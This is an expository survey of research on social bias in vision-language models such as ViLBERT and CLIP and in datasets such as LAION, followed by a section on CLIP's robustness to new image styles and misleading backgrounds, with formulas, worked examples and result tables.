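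With groups of equal size, the score lies between −2 and 2, so 1.66 is high. But if the four similarities were ten times closer together in the same pattern, the gap would be only 0.006 and the score would still be 1.66. A high score shows that the concept separates the groups cleanly, but it doesn't show whether the separation is big enough to change a label or a search result.

The score comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues developed in 2017 for text. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure associations in people. WEAT has two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. For each target word $w$ it computes

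$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and then takes the difference between the average $s$ of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the targets. The double difference is necessary because every name, male or female, may happen to lie closer to the career words. A permutation test supplies the p-value: it reassigns the names to the two sets at random many times and counts how often the difference comes out at least as large.

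### Stereotypes in fusion encoders

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, extended the test to ViLBERT and VisualBERT. In a fusion encoder, the vector for "lawyer" depends on the accompanying picture. Testing two genders and two occupations takes only four embeddings in a text model, but twelve when each word can appear with different pictures. Grounded-WEAT, for words, and Grounded-SEAT, for sentences, therefore have to specify which pictures go into each average.

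Averaging over all the pictures shows whether the model is biased at all. On photographs from Google Images, ViLBERT's scores for gender and occupation were 1.80 for single words, 1.82 for sentences and 1.55 for words in context.

Ross and her co-authors then tried to counter the stereotype by comparing "man" only with pictures of men in each occupation and "woman" only with pictures of women in each, so that the model always had visual evidence that the person did the job. The scores were practically the same, at 1.77, 1.81 and 1.64. On a test of the "angry Black woman" stereotype, matching the pictures to the group raised ViLBERT's scores from 0.26–1.13 to 1.55–1.65.

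Ross and colleagues also compared pictures that support a stereotype with pictures that contradict it, to find out how much of the bias depends on the image. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and they concluded that the bias came mainly from language. But for gender and occupation, ViLBERT scored between −0.25 and 0.40 on Google images and between 1.80 and 1.94 on images from Conceptual Captions, its training dataset, so the image mattered a great deal there. The printed formula for this comparison adds absolute values, yet several of the published scores are negative, so the results can't follow it exactly.

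The tests on race gave inconsistent results. When ViLBERT's embeddings of European American and African American names were compared with words for competence, the score was 0.87 for single words and −1.21 for words in context. A study that used only one kind of embedding could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on which it chose. Conceptual Captions and COCO, two standard collections of captioned images used for training, had too little diversity for a balanced test of race, so the team collected images from Google.

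Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, measured predictions instead of distances. They hid an object's name in a caption, such as "The man is carrying a ___", and recorded the probability that VL-BERT gave to the right word. For an object $E$ and a gender $g$, the score is

$$S(E,g)=\ln\frac{P(E\mid g)}{P(E\mid g_N)}$$

where $g_N$ is a neutral version of the input. If the probability of "purse" is 0.20 after "woman", 0.10 after "person" and 0.05 after "man", the scores are 0.69 for women and −0.69 for men. The object's overall bias is the difference between them, 1.39.

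Three comparisons, each with a different neutral baseline, separate three sources of bias. Comparing VL-BERT with text-only BERT on the same sentence isolates the effect of training on images and captions. Replacing "man" with "person" in the caption isolates the effect of the words. Comparing an input that has a photograph of a man or a woman with one that has no photograph, with "person" in both captions, isolates the effect of the picture.

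Both the text and the image affected VL-BERT's predictions. "Purse" and "apron" became more probable when the photograph showed a woman, and "briefcase" and "beer" when it showed a man, while "suit" and "wine" differed little. In some cases VL-BERT gave a higher probability to the stereotypical object than to the one in the photograph. Compared with BERT, training on image-caption pairs shifted the associations of most objects towards men, as it did in a larger list of 40 stereotyped objects.

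The case study had only 12 photographs for each object, six with women and six with men. With so few, a purse that happens to be easier to see in the women's photographs could produce part of the difference. The caption comparison avoids this problem because the photograph stays the same.

### Bias in whole captions

A caption can be biased without getting anyone's gender wrong. A captioning model might add a kitchen more often when the person is a woman, for instance. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022), by Hirota and colleagues, introduced a metric called LIC to detect this. It masks every gendered word in the captions and trains a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remains. The better and more confident the guesses, the more the captions "leak". As *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) sets out, the final metric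 is

$$\mathrm{LIC}=\mathrm{LIC}_M-\mathrm{LIC}_D$$

where $\mathrm{LIC}_M$ is the leakage of the model's captions and $\mathrm{LIC}_D$ that of the captions in the original dataset. If the scores are 0.45 and 0.40, the model has added 0.05 to a bias that was already in the human captions.

LIC measures the difference between the bias in a model's captions and the bias in its training captions, so a model that reproduces the training bias exactly scores zero. Hirota and colleagues warn that a low or zero score doesn't show that a model is unbiased. They also found that some methods designed to reduce gender errors in captions increased the bias in the rest of the caption, which a count of gender errors would not measure.

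In VLStereoSet, which Zhou, Lai and Jiang published in 2022, a model receives an image that contradicts a stereotype and must choose the best caption from a stereotypical statement, an anti-stereotypical one and an irrelevant one. The irrelevant caption helps separate bias from poor comprehension, because a model that understands neither the picture nor the text would choose it about a third of the time, while a biased model would choose the stereotypical caption. Most of the six models tested showed stereotypes in all four categories: gender, profession, race and religion.

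### CLIP and photographs of faces

Before releasing CLIP, its developers, Radford and colleagues, tested it for social bias on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race, gender and age. They added offensive labels to the ordinary ones, four for animals ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three for crime ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). CLIP gave an animal label to about 14% of the photographs of Black people, against less than 8% for every other racial group. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of the photographs of men and 9.8% of those of women. The results depended heavily on the choice of labels. When the developers added "child", CLIP put far fewer photographs of people under 20 in the crime and animal categories.

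OpenAI found in a longer report that CLIP also assigned labels such as "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024).

*DataComp* (2023), which introduced a later benchmark for building training datasets, repeated the face test on its best models. No group received animal labels, the most notorious error, more than 0.1% of the time, but this low rate did not extend to other errors. Some of the models misclassified Black men as women in 20.7% of cases, East Asian men in 19.3% and Southeast Asian men in 17%, even though their training images had blurred faces.

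### What changed when the dataset grew

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. LAION, a non-profit, built public substitutes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It released LAION-400M first, then LAION-5B, whose English part, LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion pairs. These datasets let researchers examine the kind of data such models learn from.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that the classifier scores above a probability threshold, usually 0.5. It was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. The companion paper *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of nearly 12%, a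 deliberately cautious figure that compares the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other.

In absolute terms, the increase is 46 captions per 100,000, but at the scale of LAION-2B-en, a rate of 0.344% comes to roughly eight million captions. Some of those are surely false alarms. For example, a caption urging a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, just over the threshold. Such errors affect both datasets, so they distort the total more than the comparison.

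Dataset size itself may not have caused the increase. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the data, keeping an image-caption pair only if its similarity score exceeded a threshold, and it lowered the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane's team mention this as a possible cause, along with a crawl that may have reached lower-quality parts of the web. Removing sexually explicit images still left some hateful captions in place, because the filter looked only at images.

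In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra data made the models worse. They compared OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP, that had the same architecture but different training data. The test images came from the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. The people chose their own race and gender labels from a fixed list. The models had to label each photograph "human being" or one of the seven offensive labels from the CLIP test. This table gives the percentage of photographs for which "criminal" was the top label, for models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en.

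| Group | ViT-B-16 (smaller) | ViT-B-32 (smaller) | ViT-L-14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

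With more data, the larger model labelled every group "criminal" more often. The smaller models did so less often for every group, except for white women in ViT-B-16. Among men, Black and Latino faces received the label most often in nearly every column.

In the paper's breakdown of all eight labels for the larger model, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the total share given a crime-related label hardly changed. Latino and white men show the same shift between the two labels. "Criminal" is arguably worse than "suspicious person", but reporting only the rise in "criminal" overstates how much the extra data changed the treatment of Black men. The clearest deterioration was among women, with "human being" falling by 41 points for Latina women and 56 points for white women.

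Such switches happen easily because the test multiplies each cosine similarity by 100 before the softmax, so a label that leads by only 0.03 gets about 20 times the probability of its rival. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that someone could flip the results by changing the labels, the sentence template or the architecture, and that batch size and training length, which they couldn't control, probably played a part. They argue that they made the most standard choices available and still found serious bias. This is a fair criticism of the models but weak evidence for a general law about dataset size, because the direction of the effect depends on the architecture.

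Standard accuracy measures did not reveal these problems. In the 2023 audit, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 73.9% to 75.4% when it was trained on the bigger dataset, but the share of faces it labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. The share for OpenAI's model of the same size was 13.4%. These low figures may partly reflect the label's wording, since few people on the web would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being".

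Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements that people make from faces. The larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely the structure of its facial impressions resembled that of humans. More data can thus help a model learn human prejudices, just as it helps the model learn other things.

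### The filter before the training

Datasets like LAION contain only image-text pairs selected using a CLIP model. Hong and colleagues examined this selection step on CommonPool, the 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs behind DataComp. The standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

The filter discarded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and was more likely to keep material about Western countries than about others. Some of the groups it removed more often were already scarce in the raw data, a pattern Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. If a group makes up 2% of the raw data and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs but 30% of everyone else's, its share falls to about 1.3%. The next model trains on the filtered data and may later be used as a filter itself.

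Hong's team found that large numbers of images from pornographic websites remained after both steps of filtering for explicit content. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher, David Thiel, identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

### Labelling everyone in LAION-400M

All these audits worked with samples, captions or trained models, so nobody knew, for example, how often women appeared in the images captioned "doctor". In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every visible person in the dataset.

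LAION distributes links, not images, and some links had died, so the team recovered 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the total. An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because gender was too hard to recognise in them, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label the boxes, the team first had three vision-language models classify a sample of three million by perceived gender. They kept 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the three models agreed on, and used them to fine-tune a SigLIP classifier, which then labelled the rest. They did the same for perceived race or ethnicity, with seven categories plus "unclear". The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out examples and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures somewhat overstate both classifiers' accuracy, because the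 held-out examples were also mostly easy enough for the three models to agree on.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear racial label.

The researchers next selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-related images. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the dataset. The share was 51% higher for Black people, 13% to 20% higher for Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people, and 22% lower for both white and East Asian people.

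The count doesn't show why a person appears beside the word. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "terrorist", which often occur in news reports, and the person in the photograph may be a victim, a lawyer or an actor. It also includes "battery", which more often refers to a power source than to a crime. These distinctions may not matter much for a model trained by contrastive learning, since the loss pulls the image and caption together whatever the person's role.

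Captions of men were also negative in tone more often than captions of women (33% against 21%). Among racial groups, captions of Middle Eastern people were negative most often, at 40%.

### How much of the bias the data predict

The annotations made it possible to test the common claim that biased data produce biased models. Girrbach and colleagues took several thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,617 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the proportion of women among the images captioned with it that showed only women or only men. They also used the formula at the start of this section to calculate the word's association score in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

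They then fitted a straight line that predicts the second number from the first. Its quality is measured by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_c$ is the model's bias for word $c$, $\hat y_c$ the line's prediction and $\bar y$ the average bias. A value of 1 means that all the points lie on the line, and 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the average every time.

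For the larger word list, $R^2$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women were used to compute the association score. It was highest with photographs from LAION. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was poorer on a second word list that has more adjectives and general terms.

The team also generated 742,000 images with two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, and counted how many of the images for each word showed women. For these images, $R^2$ was 0.64 with one version and 0.63 with the other. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that LAION-400M has a similar mix of people and words. Together, the results support the paper's claim that simple co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias, give or take a few percentage points.

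$R^2$ measures how well one set of numbers predicts the differences within another, so this result does not mean that the data cause 60–70% of the bias. If a model doubled every association in its data, the points would lie on a perfect line and $R^2$ would be 1, although the model itself would have added half of its bias. A tilt towards men that affected all words equally would not change $R^2$ either, because the line's intercept would absorb it.

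The unexplained 30–40% does not have to come from the architecture or the training method. Some of it is measurement noise, since a proportion based on 100 captions can easily be off by several points. Some may come from indirect associations, where a word rarely appears with women but often appears near other words that frequently do. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

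A causal interpretation is still plausible, because the model learned from these pairs and the training loss rewards it for reproducing their associations. But testing this directly would require changing the proportion of women for certain words, retraining CLIP from scratch and checking whether the scores move as the line predicts. Girrbach and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

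### Perceived race, and why its result was inconclusive

The same analysis for race gave no clear answer. The researchers attribute this to the small number of images in which non-white people appear with the words studied. If a word occurs in 100 usable images and a group makes up 2% of the dataset, the expected number of images of that group is two, and one extra image would raise the group's share by half. The scarcity is a finding about the dataset, but it leaves open whether racial bias follows co-occurrence as closely as gender bias does.

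The labels are also less certain. Two people annotated 648 images, and their agreement on race or ethnicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654. Kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of images on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ the proportion expected if they had labelled at random with the same frequencies. With eight equally common labels, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and a kappa of 0.654 would correspond to agreement on about 70% of the images. The classifier's agreement with the humans was nearly as high, at 0.638. So the classifier is about as good as another person, and the real limit is that people themselves disagree about what they see, especially between white, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East and Southeast Asian.

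Such labels record how someone looks to others. They are a reasonable basis for studying stereotypes, which also depend on appearance, but they can't establish anyone's identity. The gender labels are binary, so they leave out non-binary people. The people in the Chicago photographs chose their own labels, though again from a short list, and the set covers only 597 people. Self-chosen labels have so far been hard to collect at large scale.

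### Removing a group direction from CLIP

Retraining CLIP on a balanced dataset is expensive, so most remedies alter the embeddings of a finished model. The simplest is projection. Take the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and scale it to length one. Call the result $u$, the group direction. For any embedding $z$, the debiased version is

$$z'=z-(z\cdot u)\,u=(I-uu^{\top})\,z .$$

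The product $z\cdot u$ is the amount of $z$ that lies along the group direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount.

In two dimensions, let $u=(1,0)$, and let "nurse" be $(0.28,\,0.96)$, a photograph of a woman $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a photograph of a man $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.936 with the woman and 0.600 with the man. Projecting out $u$ changes "nurse" to $(0,\,0.96)$, and its dot product with each photograph is then 0.768.

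This example changed only the text embedding, which is enough because also projecting the image would not change their dot product. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues used this approach in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023). The matrix $I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$ removes several directions at once, where the columns of $A$ are those directions. Chuang and colleagues also calibrated the projection so that pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" are close together.

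Other methods learn the correction. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, put a few trainable vectors in front of each text query. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess a person's group from CLIP's similarity scores. Training adjusts the added vectors to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversary}}$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for matching images to texts, the second is the adversary's error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The vectors improve when the adversary fails and the matching still works.

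*DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) trains a small network to compute a residual $r(x)$ for each image embedding $x$, then adds it to get $x'=x+r(x)$. The training aims to stop classifiers from recognising the person's demographic group from $x'$, while keeping $x'$ close to $x$ to preserve the other content.

To check whether such methods help, researchers often search a balanced collection of portraits with a neutral query such as "a photo of a smart person". One common measure, skew, is the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the top results and its share of the collection. If men are half of the collection but 70% of the top results, their skew is $\ln(0.7/0.5)\approx 0.34$. A skew of zero means the two shares are equal.

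### What debiasing costs and what it leaves behind

Projection that removes the whole gender direction removes the gender a user specified along with gender stereotypes. "A woman repairing a car" and "a man repairing a car" become nearly the same query, so a user who asks for one will get both. SANER, which Hirota and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this by neutralising only descriptions that don't mention gender. It removes the association between "a doctor" and men but preserves the meaning of "a female doctor".

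Removing the direction $u$ also reduces accuracy, because $u$ never contains gender alone. Clothes, hairstyles and settings vary with gender in the training data, so some of that information is removed too. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2025), Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli re-examined earlier methods and found that many had badly damaged the match between images and texts. They traced the damage to methods that alter image and text embeddings by different amounts, which pushes matching pairs apart. Their own method first aligns the bias in the two kinds of embedding and then removes it from both. They also argue for reporting bias and matching ability together. This seems the minimum, because a model that gave every image the same embedding would show no bias but could not match images to texts.

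The bias is often still recoverable. A direction $u$ taken from two text prompts rarely equals the difference between the average embeddings of photographs of women and men, so the projection leaves part of that difference in other directions, where even a linear probe can find it. If $u$ did equal the difference, the projection would make the two averages equal, and a linear probe trained on the projected embeddings could achieve no lower loss than one that ignores the input. A nonlinear probe might still succeed, for example if one group's embeddings are more spread out than the other's.

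Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed that word embeddings retain gender information after a well-known projection method removes the gender direction. Stereotypically male and female words still formed separate clusters, and a nonlinear classifier could sort them with about 89% accuracy. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that overwrite the few coordinates of a CLIP embedding most correlated with a group. These methods leave some group information behind because it is spread over many coordinates, so the paper proposes removing a whole subspace instead.

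How much the remaining information matters depends on how the embeddings are used. In an image search that ranks pictures by cosine similarity, information that doesn't affect the ranking for any query does little harm. But if a developer trains a new classifier on the same embeddings, for example to screen job applicants, the classifier can learn to use that information.

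## CLIP under changed conditions: new image styles, misleading backgrounds and word order, 2021–2026

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, recognised sketches, cartoons and oddly placed objects far better than classifiers that matched its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Researchers have since tried to find out the causes and limits of this advantage.

### Effective robustness

A classifier that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on unusual images too, so a high score on sketches may mean only that the model is good in general. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). For the 78 models trained without any special method to make them robust, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test almost perfectly predicted accuracy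 on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by following the original procedure.

The trend among the ordinary models serves as a baseline, β, which converts a model's standard accuracy into the accuracy to expect on the shifted data. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline is a straight line when both accuracies are on the logit scale, which converts an accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

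Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. If the baseline predicts a shifted-test score of 68% for a model at 80% on the standard test and 83% for a model at 90%, the first model has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points. The second has 76 − 83 = −7 points, even though it scores higher on the shifted test.

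A method could raise ρ by lowering a model's accuracy on the standard test, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy on the shifted test. Few methods improved both. Techniques that protected models against artificial noise or blur mostly did not help with natural shifts, where the test images are real and unedited. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the best such models gained only one or two points, and one trained on 300 million Google images gained nothing.

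CLIP's gains were much larger. OpenAI's web page introducing the model, *CLIP*, compared a large CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. CLIP classified the images using only the category names, with no labelled examples. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard test photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
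| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The two models have the same standard accuracy, so the baseline predicts roughly the same shifted accuracy for both, and the last column is close to the difference in their effective robustness. The ImageNet-A figure exaggerates CLIP's lead because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network.

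OpenAI's explanation was that ImageNet models "cheat" by training for the test, like a student who studies only past exam papers, whereas CLIP had not. Radford and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's training images. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. This fits the explanation, though the researchers acknowledged that CLIP's varied training data or its use of language could also be responsible.

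CLIP's robustness seems to depend on its training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored 88%, worse than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels, and a search of its training data found almost no images that resembled those digits. CLIP's advantage over standard ImageNet models also seems confined to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared them on a wider range of changes and reports that CLIP was generally no more robust on the others.

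### Five candidate causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five of these differences: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of image it contains), the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

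Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size as the explanation. Training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same trend line, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

To test whether training on language explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and natural captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images with the captions and an ordinary classifier on the same images with the labels. Both followed the same trend on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the new CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

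Fang and colleagues then turned to a dataset that does make CLIP more robust, YFCC-15M, which has nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They trained an image network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. They labelled these images with a plain text search, without a language model. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full dataset.

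Prompts and contrastive training did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, any gain in effective robustness came with a loss of accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have produced the same gain. Image-only networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive and related losses showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the training distribution. Language still matters indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled. However, the experiments used much smaller models and datasets than OpenAI's, and the ImageNet-Captions model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. They could therefore have missed an effect of language that appears only at large scale. The explanation also doesn't identify what in the training distribution helps.

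### Similar images, whole styles and rare concepts

One possible explanation was that CLIP's web training data contained the test images. Radford and colleagues had looked for duplicates of test images in that data and found that they rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points. But a training set can contain images very similar to a test image without containing a copy of it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on the sketches least similar to anything in the training data and up to 69% on those with a duplicate there.

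To test whether such images caused the advantage, the team removed them and retrained CLIP. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. They then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than this ImageNet image was. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image above 0.6. This left the pruned dataset no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy fell on some benchmarks, but its overall performance stayed high, so similar images can't account for most of its advantage.

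For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and other researchers extracted about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings, from LAION. They compared CLIP trained only on photographs with CLIP trained on an equally large ordinary sample, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions. CLIP trained without renditions did much worse on them at every dataset size. When the researchers replaced some of the photographs with renditions, they again found that CLIP's performance on renditions depended on having them in its training data.

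These results are compatible. Deleting the training images most similar to a violin sketch leaves millions of other drawings from which CLIP can still learn how lines on paper correspond to objects, while deleting all drawings removes that opportunity. CLIP can therefore recognise a new drawing without having trained on a close match, but much of its apparent generalisation to an unfamiliar style was generalisation within a style already in its training data.

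Subject matter is a separate question from style. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao and colleagues, relates CLIP's accuracy on a concept to the number of training pairs in which the concept appears in both image and text. The comparison covers four training sets, from 3 million pairs to LAION-400M, with 17 classification and two retrieval datasets as tests. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the frequency:

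$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

On such a curve, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, so each equal gain takes ten times as much data as the one before. This is a correlation, and common concepts may also be easier to see or have more accurate captions. But it fits the other results. Pruning look-alikes barely changes how often "violin" occurs in LAION, so a frequency-based theory would also predict a small loss.

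### Misleading backgrounds

A model can also learn spurious cues from varied training data. If most photographs of polar bears show snow, for example, the model can come to rely on snow to recognise the bear. A common test for this is Waterbirds, a set of images of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

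Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that most such tests targeted the biases of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal to target CLIP's. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used to select the animals recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, the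 figures were 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

Other CLIP models also lost accuracy, but so did ImageNet models, as this selection from the results shows (in percent).

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
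| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

CLIP's accuracy dropped less on images with misleading backgrounds when the model was larger or its training data was carefully filtered, but more data alone did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds.

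To explain this, they also proposed a mathematical model in which each image has one feature that follows the animal and another that follows the background. In training, the background nearly always agrees with the animal. If the background signal is also strong and steady enough, a simplified CLIP trained on such data gets about half or more of the images wrong when the two disagree. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption, including a background such as snow. In another experiment, with artificially coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning with CLIP's loss gave no meaningful protection compared with ordinary supervised training. This agrees with Fang's finding that the loss is not what makes CLIP robust.

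The ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models is less certain. Choosing the best and worst backgrounds for a particular CLIP model guarantees that this model shows a large drop, and related models probably share some of its mistakes. ImageNet-A is biased in the opposite direction, since its images were selected using a ResNet-50. The ImageNet models' lead also shrinks among the top models. ConvNeXt-L and the DataComp-trained CLIP have almost the same easy score, and their hard scores differ by only 1.6 points.

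The backgrounds may not be the only cause of the drop, because photographs of vultures in trees may also show the birds smaller, partly hidden or in unusual poses. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on the background. A high score doesn't prove that the model attended to the animal either. In the paper's example, CLIP recognises a water ouzel from the water around it. The paper proposes measuring how much each image region contributes to the prediction and using test images that vary in a controlled way. CounterAnimal is nonetheless still used, for example in *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for editing a model's image representations.

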